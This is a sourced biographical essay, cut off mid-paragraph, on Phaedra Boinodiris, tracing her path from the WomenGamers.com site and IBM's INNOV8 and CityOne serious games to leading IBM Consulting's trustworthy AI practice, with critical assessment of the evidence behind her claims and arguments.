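# Phaedra Boinodiris: a professional biography, from WomenGamers.com and IBM serious games to trustworthy AI

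## Who is Phaedra Boinodiris, and how did she start in games?

Phaedra Boinodiris is an American technologist who leads the trustworthy AI practice at IBM Consulting, which advises other organisations on technology. IBM's current biography of her, *Phaedra Boinodiris*, includes both "Trustworthy AI" and "Responsible AI" in her job title, and IBM means the same thing by both.

Trustworthy AI is AI that its makers build and govern to be fair, explainable, transparent, robust and protective of privacy. Boinodiris came to it from games, and at IBM she first made her name in serious games. A serious game is one whose main purpose is something other than entertainment, such as training people, explaining a system or solving a problem. Gamification means adding game elements such as points, levels or rewards to an activity that is not a game, as when a sales team uses a leaderboard.

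Much of the published material about Boinodiris comes from her, IBM or her old university. Speaker biographies are the most common kind. The education conference SXSW EDU published one in 2019, and its organisers note that programme descriptions come from participants. Fairygodboss' *Gaming for Good* (2018), a long interview on a careers site for women, was labelled "Sponsored by IBM". Independent reporters wrote about her between 2000 and about 2006. Their articles include dates and figures that the biographies omit, though they also rely on interviews with her and her sister. When a dated report disagrees with a later biography, the report deserves more weight.

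### Family, education and a first company

Both of Boinodiris's parents worked at IBM, according to *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a November 2015 profile by UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In a December 2018 WUNC radio interview, *A Tech Ethicist Who Believes Games Can Do Good*, she described a grandmother whose five daughters all made careers in the sciences, and a home with computers lying around in various states of repair. She and her sister Ismini took the computers apart, rebuilt them and wrote their own games. The sisters told Technician, N.C. State University's student newspaper, that their first console was a ColecoVision with an Atari add-on, and that they also had an early PC with text adventures and mathematics titles.

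Boinodiris studied mathematics and computer science at Chapel Hill. She later told Fairygodboss that universities had no degree track in game design at the time. The business school's 2015 profile lists her as "BS '94, MBA '08". Its 2013 notice of alumni prizes survives as a copy on an investment firm's site, Plexus Capital's *UNC Kenan-Flagler Presents Alumni Awards* (2013). The notice has the same years but lists an AB (bachelor of arts) instead of a BS, so the type of her first degree is unsettled. The years are probably right, though both documents come from the same school and so aren't independent evidence. A magazine writer put her age at 27 in early 2000, which fits a graduation in 1994. Neither document includes the year she started either degree, but a full-time American MBA normally takes two years, so she would have started hers in 2006.

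After her first degree, she and her mother set up a firm that wrote custom software for other companies and, according to the business school, worked game design into some of it. The accounts that mention her mother do not name the firm, but it was probably Atlantis Internet Technologies, an IBM business partner that specialised in WebSphere, IBM's software for running applications on web servers. *Corporate Serious Games* (Boinodiris, 2008), a blog post with a short biography at the end, lists Atlantis as her first venture. Both versions place the company just before the games site, so it is reasonable to treat them as one firm.

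The founding date of Atlantis is less certain. The 2008 biography credits her with ten years as an entrepreneur, which would put the start in about 1998. The SXSW EDU biography gives fourteen years, which may count all the time between her 1994 degree and her 2008 MBA. There is no record of Atlantis's revenue, staff numbers or closing date.

### WomenGamers.com

Phaedra's second company was Ismini's idea, or at least Ismini pressed for it. The sisters played games, as did their friends and cousins, but they had noticed that games magazines and websites were aimed at young men. In July 1999 they launched WomenGamers.com from Raleigh, North Carolina. The site published reviews, news, and articles about how games depicted women and about women who worked in the industry.

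That launch date is solid, since a business profile written within months of it and the company's 2004 publicity agree. The biography in *Corporate Serious Games* says the company started "7 years ago", which would mean 2001 if counted from June 2008. She or a colleague probably wrote the biography in 2006, when seven years was correct, and reused it. A later incorporation does not explain the different date, because the early profile already refers to WomenGamers.com Inc.

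The early profile, *Will women playing games work for her?*, contains the only business figures for the site. In its first six months the company took in about $5,000, mostly from advertising and commissions on game sales. Boinodiris told the magazine that this was more than she had expected at that stage. The company had 1,300 members and five full-time employees, who worked mostly for stock, a common arrangement among internet start-ups in early 2000.

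The site had a search engine, Gamequest, that took into account how much violence and nudity a user would tolerate. This suited parents as well as players, and the company tried to attract people who bought games for their families. WomenGamers.com earned a commission if a visitor went on to buy a game.

The profile's writer noted that a site that profits when readers buy the games it reviews has a reason to praise them. Boinodiris answered that readers could look at the reviews for themselves, and that the site gave "extremely high ratings" to very few games. The writer checked and found that the average score in early February was 7.7 out of 10, and that few games scored below 5.

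Both of them could be right. An average of 7.7 with hardly any tens is possible if most scores fall between about 6 and 9. A generous average doesn't prove that commissions biased the reviews, because a tiny staff may well choose to cover games it expects to like. A fair test would compare the site's scores with those that reviewers without a commission gave the same games, but nobody seems to have done that. The company later also sold advice to game publishers who wanted to reach women, so the site could be reviewing a client's games. No one has produced evidence that this affected a score, but the company should have published a policy on conflicts of interest, and there is no sign in the coverage that it did.

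Boinodiris told WUNC that at first it was hard to get publishers to send the site games for review. Ismini, who by then had worked in a games shop and for the games company Interactive Magic, told Technician that she left messages with publishers and developers and heard nothing back. By the time of that interview, in about 2006, companies were approaching the sisters with games to review, advertising and requests for consulting. This account comes from the sisters, who named no clients, but the industry's interest in women was certainly growing.

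Estimates of the neglected audience's size varied with the source and with what was counted. Boinodiris told the business magazine in 2000 that women made up 43% of gamers. In 2004 the Entertainment Software Association, the American industry's trade body, put the figure at 39%. Technician, citing the sisters' site, gave women's share as almost 49% for PC games and 51% for consoles, but those were shares of consumers, who could include people buying for their sons. In *Video gaming industry (finally) sees women*, a Washington Post story by Vargas (2004), the association's president, Douglas Lowenstein, cautioned that the share of women among the most "passionate" players was well below that of men. Many of the women in the totals were playing card and puzzle games online, so a publisher of expensive console games could accept the 39% figure and still doubt that these women would buy its products.

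The sisters replied that marketing was much of the reason fewer girls than boys played games. Ismini pointed to early Atari advertisements aimed at whole families. She argued that the industry later focused on males between 13 and 25, then took the resulting gap as evidence that girls weren't interested in games. She cited *King's Quest IV*, an adventure game with a princess as its lead. Colleagues warned its designer, Roberta Williams, that it would not sell, but by Ismini's account it outsold every other game in the series.

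Boinodiris told Vargas that asking what women want to play is like asking what kind of films they want to watch. She wanted more and better female characters, games that did not force the player to be a man, and advertising that acknowledged that women played, rather than pink games. J.C. Herz, who had written a history of video games, dismissed talk of "girl games" as nonsense in the same story, and the two women's views on this were closer than they might sound. But the sisters once discussed opening a studio to make games specifically for women, which is a little inconsistent with the argument that women's tastes are as varied as men's.

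### The 2004 scholarship

Training more women to make games was one remedy for men making games for themselves. On 26 August 2004 the company announced a Game Development Scholarship for Women with The Guildhall, the games school of Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas. The school's 18-month programme cost $37,000, and the scholarship was to pay half, about $18,500. About two weeks later, CBS News' *Women Gamers Seek Next Level* reported that two of The Guildhall's 100 students were women.

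*WomenGamers.com and Southern Methodist University Present Women's Scholarship* (2004) announced the "first-ever women's-only, industry-funded scholarship" to attend SMU's programme. The claim was modest because it covered only scholarships that were restricted to women, funded by the games industry, and for use at one school. Engadget's *SMU offers Videogame scholarship, for women* (2004) likewise reported it as the first women's scholarship for the school's own programme.

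Her biographies now regularly make a much larger claim, that she started the first scholarship in the United States for women to take degrees in game design and development. The N.C. Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2019) repeated it in publicity for a talk, and Kenan Institute's *Phaedra Boinodiris* calls the scholarship the "first national scholarship program". The claim dates back to at least September 2004, when CBS News described the award as "believed to be" the first video game scholarship for women in the nation, without identifying who believed it. The Spokesman-Review printed the same story on 9 September. The 2008 biography, which ties the award to an honour from the association Women in Games International, makes the claim without that qualification.

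The national claim may be true. None of these sources mentions an earlier American award for women in game development, and a similar one came later. In April 2005, Electronic Arts' *EA and USC Team Up to Offer First Female Scholarship* announced a place for one high-school girl at a four-week summer camp. That "first" also applied to a single programme. But nobody reports having checked the national claim, and its usual wording is partly wrong, because the Guildhall awarded a certificate in 2004, not a degree. The safest wording is "one of the first", from KMWorld's *Connect with Phaedra Boinodiris*.

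No student is known to have received money from the 2004 fund. When it was announced, it had no named donors, and Mary-Margaret.com, a recruitment firm for the games industry, was still helping to find companies that might give. Jennifer Canada, the Guildhall student at the centre of the CBS News story, had already enrolled, and the reporter did not describe her as a holder of the award. By October 2009, SMU had announced that women at the Guildhall could compete for $10,000 a year from the games industry's charitable foundation. That money came from a different fund, which was also open to minority students, so it does not show what became of the 2004 fund.

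WomenGamers.com tried again. Beth A. (2006), in *DigiPen and Womengamers.com Announce Joint Scholarship*, reported five awards of $2,000 for women entering DigiPen Institute of Technology, a games programming school, in September 2007. The sums were smaller, $10,000 in all, but the awards were for degree courses, with a set number available and a deadline. The names of the winners, if there were any, are not on record either.

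### The end of the site and the return to Chapel Hill

The site outlived many internet companies founded the same year. *Women You Should Get To Know* (Green, 2007) still listed Boinodiris as its chief executive in April 2007 and described its reviews, news, careers section and scholarships. The biography in *Corporate Serious Games* presents it as still running in June 2008 and as one of the largest women's gaming portals on the internet, but if that text dates from 2006, as the arithmetic suggests, it is poor evidence for 2008. No closing date is on record. Fairygodboss described both of her companies as successful and long-lasting. WomenGamers.com was active for nearly eight years, which supports "long-lasting", but the only evidence that it was successful is the $5,000.

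By the time of Green's article she was probably a student again. In considering the idea of a games studio, she had realized how little she knew about accounting and finance, and she also wanted to understand how to raise venture capital. So she enrolled in the full-time MBA at Kenan-Flagler, where an IBM vice-president noticed her through a case competition in her first year.

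## What did she build at IBM in serious games, and did the games work?

### The Duke and UNC competition

IBM sponsored the case competition, an annual contest between graduate business students at Duke University and the University of North Carolina. It asked the teams for an innovative way to explain business process management (BPM) to people without a technical background. BPM is the practice of mapping, measuring and improving the steps in an organisation's work, and the term also covers the software that IBM and others sell for it. An insurer might use BPM to trace a claim from the first phone call to the payment, find the desk where claims pile up, and test the effect of adding staff there.

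Boinodiris proposed a strategy game. She told Fairygodboss that a teammate argued with her until two in the morning because he thought games were for children and IBM was too conservative to buy the idea. She replied with the kind of audience figures she had used at WomenGamers.com, and he left the team. The others presented the idea the next day. One of the judges, the IBM vice-president who noticed her, asked whether she could have a proof of concept ready in three months. Smart Cities Dive's October 2010 article *The Art of the Serious Game* identifies the judge as Sandy Carter of IBM's software group and says Carter hired Boinodiris as an intern to design the game.

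Boinodiris is the only source for the quarrel with the teammate. The competition is better documented. When IBM (2007) announced the finished game, it said the idea came from the competition, but it did not name any students.

### INNOV8, from sales aid to teaching material

IBM released the game, INNOV8, in November 2007. (The Smart Cities Dive article dates it to 2009, which is wrong for the original game but may refer to a later version.) INNOV8 is a single-player game set in a three-dimensional office. The player joins a fictional firm called After, Inc. as a consultant and has to improve its customer service process.

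*Educating Information Systems Students on Business Process Management (BPM) through Digital Gaming* (Lawler and Joseph, 2010) describes three levels of the game. In the first, the player explores the offices and talks to the staff to learn how the existing process runs, then models it. In the second, the player designs a better process, and in the third, the player monitors the new process and keeps its performance up. A player who gives unsatisfactory answers cannot move on. The game takes about an hour. Datamation, a technology magazine, covered it among its product awards and reported that players who succeed win a promotion while those who fail end up "in the gutter". A finance student at Brandeis University told the magazine that he landed in the gutter the first time because he hadn't taken the game seriously. He read the instructions more carefully the second time and got the promotion.

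A later version, INNOV8 2.0, kept the office setting and put more emphasis on numbers. Grace explains in *Digital Game-Based Learning*, a master's dissertation from Johannesburg, that the player first gathers facts about a call centre, then changes parts of the process model and runs simulations to see how close the results come to the company's targets. The score depends on how well the player optimises the model.

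Boinodiris originally planned a sales tool, not teaching material. In her 2008 blog post *Corporate Serious Games*, she called her idea a "point of sale" game, short and compelling, that IBM could leave with clients. She got the idea at a demonstration by a North Carolina studio, which had built a simulation that showed generals within minutes where the bottlenecks were and where to direct their attention. She reasoned that a company selling any complex system could use a game in the same way. This made sense for BPM software, whose benefits are hard to picture before it is installed.

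IBM instead gave the pilot to business schools, to win MBA students over to BPM in a class with a teacher present. The response surprised Boinodiris. The game attracted press coverage and helped with recruitment, MBA schools offered to help write scenarios for the next version, and engineering schools wanted IBM's help in developing game design degrees. IBM supplied the game free through its Academic Initiative, which gave nearly 2,000 member universities access to its software and course materials. IBM also stood to gain, because some of those MBA students would later choose software for their employers.

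Outside universities, IBM trained some of its own staff with the game, and IBM (2010) reported that the insurer Farmers had piloted it with call-centre agents.

### CityOne

By 2010 Boinodiris was IBM's Serious Games Program Manager. The company released her next game, CityOne, on 4 October that year as part of its campaign to sell technology for "smarter" cities. She told Smart Cities Dive that players could try it for 20 minutes or stay and learn in depth how cities were using different technologies.

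CityOne is a city simulation in which the player runs the energy, water, banking and retail industries, each with its own budget. Each turn, the player faces a problem, gets advice from a consultant and picks one of several actions, each with a cost and some benefits. Good choices raise the score and the satisfaction of residents and businesses. A game lasts ten turns, with problems drawn from more than 100 scenarios. In one retail mission, the player owns an electronics shop and has to track stock through the supply chain well enough to react to delays.

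In IBM's water crisis mission, a city's water use is growing twice as fast as its population, its supplies are strained and possibly polluted, and energy costs are rising. Almost half the water leaks out of the pipes. The player has to deliver the best water quality at the lowest cost, in real time.

Fixing leaks is the obvious place to begin. Suppose the city loses 45 litres of every 100 it pumps, so that 55 reach customers. Cutting the loss to 25 litres would deliver 75, or 36% more water from the same source with roughly the same pumping. To do this, the city has to know where the pipes are leaking, and it might buy sensors and software to find out. IBM's business interest and sensible water policy coincide here, at least until the city has to pay for digging up the pipes.

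The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency supplied content for the game, with a notice that the agency did not endorse any product. IBM also connected CityOne to an online service where players could discuss the game's process models with each other and with IBM's industry experts. *IBM Launches Sim Game To Tackle City Challenges* (Schaffhauser, 2010) reported that the service grouped people by industry and by player type, with labels such as "The Pragmatic Leader" and "The Evader". A player who asked IBM's experts there about a real water system would be talking to a possible supplier.

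### Her five-step method

*Playing to Win* (Boinodiris, 2013), published in a National Academy of Engineering volume, set out a method for planning a serious game. She complained that companies constantly underestimate the work and assume that a few interns with "game skills" can do it. Her example of a good puzzle was Foldit, in which thousands of players helped to map the structure of an enzyme relevant to HIV. The method fits INNOV8 well, though she did not apply it to that game, and it exposes a problem with the game.

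The first step is to choose the measure that will prove the game was worth the money. She put this first because the choice can change the game's whole architecture. For a game that trains salespeople, the measure has to show that players understand their trade better than non-players. A physics game for eleven-year-olds should teach them at least as well as traditional methods do. INNOV8 would have needed two measures. As a sales aid, it should have made clients who played more likely to buy BPM software than clients who only heard the usual pitch. Once IBM gave it to universities, players should have learned more about BPM than students who spent the same hours on something else.

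Next, the designer writes down what the game should teach, in as much detail as possible. For INNOV8, the lessons could reasonably be to find out how a process really runs before changing it, look for the bottleneck, test a change before paying for it, and keep measuring afterwards.

She considers the third step, matching puzzles or experiences to those points, the hardest. INNOV8's first level does this well. Analysts in real companies learn about a process by questioning the people who carry it out, so a player who walks around After, Inc. asking questions is practising the same skill.

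The designer chooses a genre only after that. INNOV8 combines first-person exploration with a business simulation. Boinodiris thought city simulations and strategy games were especially good for explaining complex systems, and CityOne is in that tradition.

The choice of platform comes last, and it depends on how long the audience will play, whether they will play alone, whether the game has to run in a browser or on a phone, and how often its content will need updating. INNOV8 was a single-player download, which suited a one-hour computer lab better than group teaching. Students in New York later said they would have liked to play in teams.

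Her best-known warning, from a passage on hiring a game studio, is against "chocolate-covered broccoli", meaning dull teaching material coated with a game. She advises clients to check whether the studio's earlier games suited the lessons they taught, and to avoid any studio whose idea of a great game is a multiple-choice questionnaire.

She was just as impatient with the crudest gamification, and wrote that serious gaming takes more than awarding points and digital badges to whoever answers the most emails. In 2014 she published the book *Serious Games for Business* with Peter Fingar, a writer on business processes. Her later job titles at IBM covered both gamification and serious games.

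### IBM's figures for INNOV8

Accounts of INNOV8 often include two claims of success from IBM's side: that more than 1,000 universities used the game, and that it became the top source of sales leads for IBM's BPM business.

The number of universities using the game grew. At the launch, IBM said that more than 30 colleges had already put it into their programmes. Some months later, Datamation reported that only 25 had planned to pilot it at launch and that over 100 schools were now using it. On 4 October 2010, the Smart Cities Dive article gave the figure as more than 1,000 universities. IBM's press release of the same day gave it as "1000 universities and organizations", which is a smaller claim because it includes companies such as Farmers. It is also unclear what counted as use, so a professor who downloaded the game once could have counted the same as a department that taught with it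 every year.

The claim about sales leads appears in the Smart Cities Dive article without a number or a named source. The article closes by asking readers which serious games IBM should make next, so its writer was probably close to the company. The claim is still plausible, because a lead is only the name of a possible customer and a free game is a good way to collect names. The number of those people who bought something would satisfy step one of Boinodiris's method, but IBM does not seem to have published it.

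### What happened in classrooms

The most detailed early study by university teachers is Lawler and Joseph's at Pace University in New York. They surveyed 39 graduate students in three semesters of 2008 and 2009, asking them to rate how well each part of an information systems course had helped them learn about BPM, on a scale up to 8. Research projects had the highest average at 6.98, followed by case discussions at 6.58, INNOV8 at 5.93 and the textbook at 4.98.

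This is a respectable result for the game, because students spent about four and a half to eight hours playing and reviewing it, whereas the projects and discussions ran all semester and counted for 80% of the grade. Students also wanted the next class to have the game (6.82). But they averaged only 4.33 on whether they had learned more from it than they would have from another discussion report, and one student found it "more fun than learning".

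The ratings need to be read with care. "Very strongly disagree" scored 1 and "neither agree nor disagree" scored 0, so any neutral answers included in an average lowered it more than the strongest disagreement did. The game appeared to beat case discussions on one skill, problem-solving, by 6.54 to 6.49. But 6.54 matches the average for a question about whether the game allowed enough time to solve problems. The average was 6.21 for the question about whether it made students solve more problems. The lead author also taught the course, and students received extra credit for filling in the survey.

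Boughzala, Tantan and Lang (2015), in *Feedback on the Integration of a Serious Game in the Business Process*, tried INNOV8 in a master's course on modelling business processes. Students and teachers were quite positive, but they found little potential in the game for novices. This is awkward because the game began as a way to explain BPM to people who knew nothing about it. It may matter less for the original sales idea, since a client can become interested without being able to model a process.

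Joubert and Roodt (2010), in *The Relationship Between Prior Game Experience And Digital Game-Based Learning*, gave 41 South African school-leavers two hours with INNOV8 during a university careers week. When asked whether they now understood BPM better, the students gave an average rating of 3.61 out of 5, between neutral and agreement. Most had played computer games before, but prior experience made no difference to how much they felt they had learned. The study did not test what they knew, and its participants were teenagers considering a computing degree at an event meant to recruit them.

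The study that came closest to testing learning involved 24 students in a third-year business process management course at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Grace and Cohen presented it at a conference as *Business Process Management and Digital Game Based Learning* (2016), and Grace's dissertation has the full results. The students answered a survey a week for three weeks before playing INNOV8 2.0, and another afterwards. Grace then compared their answers to the last survey with their marks in a written test, a practical test and an exam, taken one week, one month and two months after the course.

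The students' interest in the subject hardly changed. Their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.78 points on a seven-point scale between the second survey and the last, a statistically significant drop. Grace took this as a good sign that the game had shown students how much they still had to learn. That may be right, but the comparison with the first survey, which included the most students (19, against 13 for the second), shows almost no change. Also, no group took the course without the game, so a hard final week of lectures could have had the same effect.

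None of the survey measures correlated significantly with marks. A separate regression linked motivation to the first written test, but only at the looser 10% threshold, and the game had not raised motivation. Students who felt more immersed in the game were more interested in BPM, so Grace and Cohen concluded that such games must be immersive to motivate. It could equally be that students who already liked process mapping found the game more absorbing.

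Two other studies had more favourable results. *Measuring learning motivation of students in supply chain management games setting* reports an experiment in which INNOV8 significantly improved motivation compared with ordinary classes. In *Games As Student Groundwork For Business Management Training*, Păvăloiu (2017) asked 41 master's students in Bucharest to grade the later INNOV8 games, which covered traffic, supply chains and customer service. For analytic and strategic thinking, 85% gave the games at least 7 out of 10. Only 58% did so for process discovery (working out how an organisation really operates), although some students probably did not know the term.

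Students generally liked INNOV8, and those at Pace preferred it to a textbook. It is still unclear whether it taught them more about BPM than other methods would have, because these studies relied on students' opinions of their own learning, and the only one that looked at marks had no comparison group.

### The case against CityOne

CityOne was reviewed rather than tested in classrooms. An analyst at Forrester, a technology research firm, played it the day after its release and reviewed it in *CityOne, IBM's new Smarter City Simulation game, is interesting*. The right answers seemed fairly obvious, and one option was to ignore the problem, yet the analyst did not score well. Feeling overwhelmed after ten turns gave the analyst some sense of what city leaders face. But the analyst doubted that they would play it to study their own problems, and called it "a really catchy awareness tool for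 global marketing and sales".

GreenMonk's *IBM launches city simulation game, CityOne* (2011) was harsher. The reviewer had to fill in a long registration form before playing and suspected it was meant to generate sales leads. Each event in the game offered three options, and he found he could win simply by choosing whichever looked most like an IBM product. He thought a less commercial game might have spread widely, and called this one a "near-miss".

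If he was right about the answers, the game had a more serious fault than a heavy sales pitch. A city with leaking pipes might do better to replace the oldest ones or change its water prices than to buy software, and a game that always rewards buying software cannot help anyone weigh those choices. Choosing from three options is also uncomfortably close to the questionnaire that Boinodiris would later tell clients to run from. In CityOne's defence, each decision set up later challenges. Forrester's *IBM Shows Why Tech Companies Should Take Serious Games Seriously*, a second and much warmer post, pointed this out and praised the game for showing buyers where a company's products fit.

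Both Forrester posts treat CityOne as marketing, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. Boinodiris never hid the game's marketing side. She told Schaffhauser that the aim was to help explain how "industry solutions" could address serious problems in industry and local government. IBM's press release described the game more grandly, as a way to help civic leaders discover how to improve their cities.

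She was also frank about CityOne's limits. She told Smart Cities Dive that commercial simulations could take four or five years and hundreds of programmers, while she had put CityOne together in a few months with a couple of coders. She hoped eventually to connect it to actual city data so that people could run more realistic simulations. Her ambition to connect games to real data and processes later led her to disaster preparedness and, through that, to a Texas classroom where students were building a game with IBM's Watson.

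## How did she move into AI ethics, and what does she do and argue at IBM Consulting?

### From a Texas classroom to AI ethics

David Conover, a computer science teacher at a disadvantaged high school, taught the Texas class and had his students design serious games and write business plans for them. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sponsored their project, a game to teach other children about pandemics. Players flew a nanobot through the human body in a sort of "Medical Minecraft".

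The students wanted players to be able to question Watson, IBM's AI system, without leaving the game, for example about how to recognise the symptoms of Ebola or what to do about a nearby tuberculosis outbreak. Conover phoned Boinodiris for help, and she was soon talking to the class regularly over Skype, she told Fairygodboss. She helped the students connect Watson to the game, then flew out with an IBM film crew to make a short documentary about them.

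INNOV8 could oversimplify a call centre without hurting anyone, but a game that answers a teenager's questions about Ebola has to be right, and the teenager can't easily check whether it is. Neither Fairygodboss nor WUNC reported whether anyone had tested Watson's answers.

By March 2018, Conover's students could intern at IBM's Watson lab in Texas. They had also used a second-hand brainwave monitor from eBay to rebuild the toy Hungry Hungry Hippos so that a player won by calming down. They hoped the toy would relieve stress in children having chemotherapy, and they were planning to try it at Dell Children's Hospital. In December, Boinodiris told WUNC that the trials were under way.

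She also used what she learned from the class in an IBM programme for schools. Its first course taught children to build empathetic chatbots to help with problems such as stress and cyberbullying. The Kenan Institute credits her with helping to start IBM's first programme for school-age children, which was probably this one. A bullied child may believe that such a chatbot really understands, so the course's teachers would have had good reason to think about what a chatbot should and shouldn't say.

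In March 2018, Boinodiris was on IBM's Blockchain team. A blockchain is a shared record that many parties can add to but none can secretly change. She was promoting its use in education and was due to give a keynote on the subject at IBM's Think conference that month. By December, WUNC was introducing her as a "tech ethicist" and asking about her current work in AI ethics, although blockchain in education was still on the agenda. She therefore came to be called an ethicist during 2018, a year before the date usually given for her consulting practice.

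Her argument about AI resembled her reason for starting WomenGamers.com. She told WUNC that she had started the site to give women a voice in the games market, and she told Fairygodboss that people now had a chance to have a voice in AI and blockchain.

### The practice at IBM Consulting

The 2019 date comes from her biography on eSpeakers, a booking site for speakers, which describes her as the practice's founder. KMWorld and the speaker page for a 2025 event in Jaén, Spain, say she co-founded it, and IBM's own biographies say only that she leads it, so "co-founded" is safer.

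Her earlier titles also suggest that she did not begin as sole head. VentureBeat's *Phaedra Boinodiris, IBM* lists her as an executive consultant on the "Trust in AI" team. UNC Kenan-Flagler and VoiceAmerica, an internet radio network, both call her "business transformation leader" for the Responsible AI consulting group. None of the three pages is dated, so the order of the two titles is uncertain. She was global lead for Trustworthy AI by 8 April 2024, the date of the AI Interrogator podcast episode *Trustworthy AI and Ethics with IBM Consulting's Phaedra Boinodiris*. IBM has called her "global leader" or "global lead" since then.

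The practice teaches clients to govern AI. IBM's *Trust in AI requires human accountability* describes a three-to-six-month programme that begins with AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge of how AI systems work, and how they fail, to question them. The trainees are the people who will build, buy or govern AI for the client. They work in mixed teams on a case from their own organisation, and ask why the investment suits the organisation's strategy, what could go wrong, and which requirements would reduce the risk.

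Suppose a bank wants software to sort complaints. The software should put urgent complaints first, which is a functional requirement because it concerns what the system does. It should also work equally well on complaints in Spanish and show staff why it ranked one complaint above another. These are non-functional requirements, which concern how well the system does its job. A team of programmers might write down only the functional requirement, while a complaints clerk would probably think of the others.

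The trainees also learn to read audit results and AI Factsheets, IBM's standard records of what a model is for and how it performs. Meanwhile, the consultants examine how the client governs AI now and recommend staff, skills, processes and tools. They also help the client set up a pilot of watsonx.governance, IBM's software for tracking and auditing AI models. IBM's *AI governance consulting* also offers advice on regulation and help setting up ethics boards, and lists Boinodiris as one of two experts to contact.

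IBM names no clients in these descriptions. In the IBM interview *Agentic AI and what we should understand*, Boinodiris mentioned AI systems that IBM delivered for major banks to sort complaints, for drug companies to draft regulatory documents, and for appliance makers to handle unusual customer questions. She did not say that her own practice had governed these systems, and the results of its governance work are unclear.

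### The ethics board and the Center of Excellence

IBM also governs its own AI through its AI Ethics Board, now the Responsible Technology Board, which reviews uses of AI and sets company-wide policy. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board. IBM dates the board's mandate to 2019, though *How IBM Consulting brings a valuable and responsible approach to AI*, by Goyal, Varshney and Rozsa, puts its formal creation in 2018.

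Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI* points out that a central board cannot watch every project in a company with more than 345,000 employees. IBM therefore has trained representatives, called "focal points", in each business unit. A consultant who thought a client's hiring system was unfair would go to the focal point, who could deal with the problem or, IBM explains, escalate it to the board.

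The biographies disagree about which of these roles Boinodiris has. eSpeakers lists her as a board member, while an earlier IBM biography calls her the board's "focal for all of consulting". IBM's wording is more likely to be right because it is more specific and describes a defined job. The job is awkward because it makes her responsible for raising concerns about the projects of the division that employs her, though it helps that she can take a case to a board outside that division.

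She also leads IBM's Trustworthy AI Center of Excellence, or co-leads it, according to IBM's *The Power of Representation* and her biography at the technology site Techstrong.ai. The Center trains IBM staff and is open to any employee interested in AI ethics. People from different countries and professions work together on real projects to see whom a system might harm. IBM calls this being "client zero", meaning it tries its advice on itself before selling it.

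### *AI for the Rest of Us*

Boinodiris set out her case for a general audience in *AI for the Rest of Us* (2023), written with Beth Rudden, a former IBM distinguished engineer who now runs the software company Bast AI. In March 2025 the two reviewed their argument in *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later*.

Boinodiris's argument starts from trust in AI, which she calls a "socio-technical" problem, meaning that it depends on people and organisations as well as on software. She thinks the people are the hardest part. According to an IBM article on diversity in AI, companies increasingly ask the owner of a model to fill in a risk form before launch, and a common response is to ask how a model could be unfair if it collects no personally identifiable information. Such a model can easily be unfair, because a lender's model that never sees a name can still use postcodes, which in a segregated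 city are closely linked to race. Adding another question to the form won't help an owner who doesn't know this, but a colleague who grew up in a postcode the model penalises might.

Rudden and Boinodiris treat the law as only a minimum, because a system can be "lawful but awful". Their example of biased hiring tools is not ideal, since employment law already forbids a good deal of discrimination. A better example would be an insurer's chatbot that stays within the law but makes cancelling a policy exhausting. Regulators may never object to such a chatbot, so someone inside the company has to raise the problem.

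The person accountable for AI needs a budget and the power to say no. In *Trust in AI requires human accountability*, a first-person piece very probably by Boinodiris, the author describes asking large audiences who in their organisation is accountable for AI. The most common answer is "no one". The second is "We don't use AI", which is usually wrong because so much purchased software now contains it, and the third is "everyone", which in practice is close to "no one". Rudden and Boinodiris complain that some organisations ask interns to run million-dollar systems. They want funded teams that can audit in-house and purchased AI, and contracts that let customers spot-check a vendor's system.

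These are sensible proposals, and the one on contracts is the most useful. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can't get access to the vendor's training data just by asking, but it has some bargaining power before it signs the contract.

Boinodiris has applied the same ideas to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the *Agentic AI* interview she described agents as several models run in sequence, each using the previous one's output. That is closer to a pipeline than to most agents, which choose their next step as they go, but it explains why she wants every step to be observable. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time.

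In December 2024, Boinodiris chose AI literacy as the most important ethical issue of the coming year, with accountability a close second (Boinodiris, 2024, *AI ethics and governance in 2025*). She reasoned that nobody can deal with bias, privacy or job losses while many people don't know they are using AI. She also hoped the European Union would show other countries how to certify independent auditors.

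She has taken this message to many audiences, illustrating it with her own hand-drawn comics. KMWorld lists her as a conference speaker for 2025 and 2026. In *Welcome from the Chair*, a Public Sector Network talk for government staff, she again named people and culture as the biggest challenge, because human biases get into AI through the data people choose.

### Do varied teams build better AI?

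The most distinctive part of Boinodiris's argument is that linguists, philosophers, parents, young people and others from different social backgrounds should help design AI from the start, alongside data scientists. Rudden and Boinodiris put it more bluntly: "if your AI team looks like a frat house, your tech will, too". They cite the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, but she was writing in 1977 about lopsided groups in corporations, and they extended her ideas to AI themselves.

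An IBM survey reported by AIwire (2022) found that AI teams were "5.5 times less inclusive of women" than their organisations' workforces. It is harder to tell whether this made the AI worse.

"It's not about morality; it's about math," Boinodiris said in the 2024 interview. The IBM article on diversity spells out the mathematics, which is the diversity prediction theorem. Let several people each predict a number. If *c* is their average prediction, *θ* the true value and *s*ᵢ the prediction of person *i*, then

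$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(s_i-c)^2$$

The group's squared error always equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions. The article summarizes this as meaning that a group with large diversity has a small error, which isn't always true. Diversity helps when it doesn't reduce individual accuracy too much. Suppose the true value is 100 and two forecasters both say 98, so their average is off by 2. If somebody who says 104 replaces one of them, the average becomes 101, off by only 1, even though the newcomer is a worse forecaster. If the newcomer says 58 instead, the average falls to 78, and the group is far more diverse but far less accurate.

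The article also cites a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups of weaker problem solvers could beat groups of stronger ones. That result came from a mathematical model and computer simulations, where diversity meant different methods of solving problems. Only an experiment with people can settle whether those of different sexes or ethnic groups make usefully different errors when they build AI.

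For their experiment in *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's mathematics test scores from the sort of facts found in a job application. Most of the engineers were in a university training course, and 60 were freelancers. Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also altered only the gender on some applications to see whether the prediction changed.

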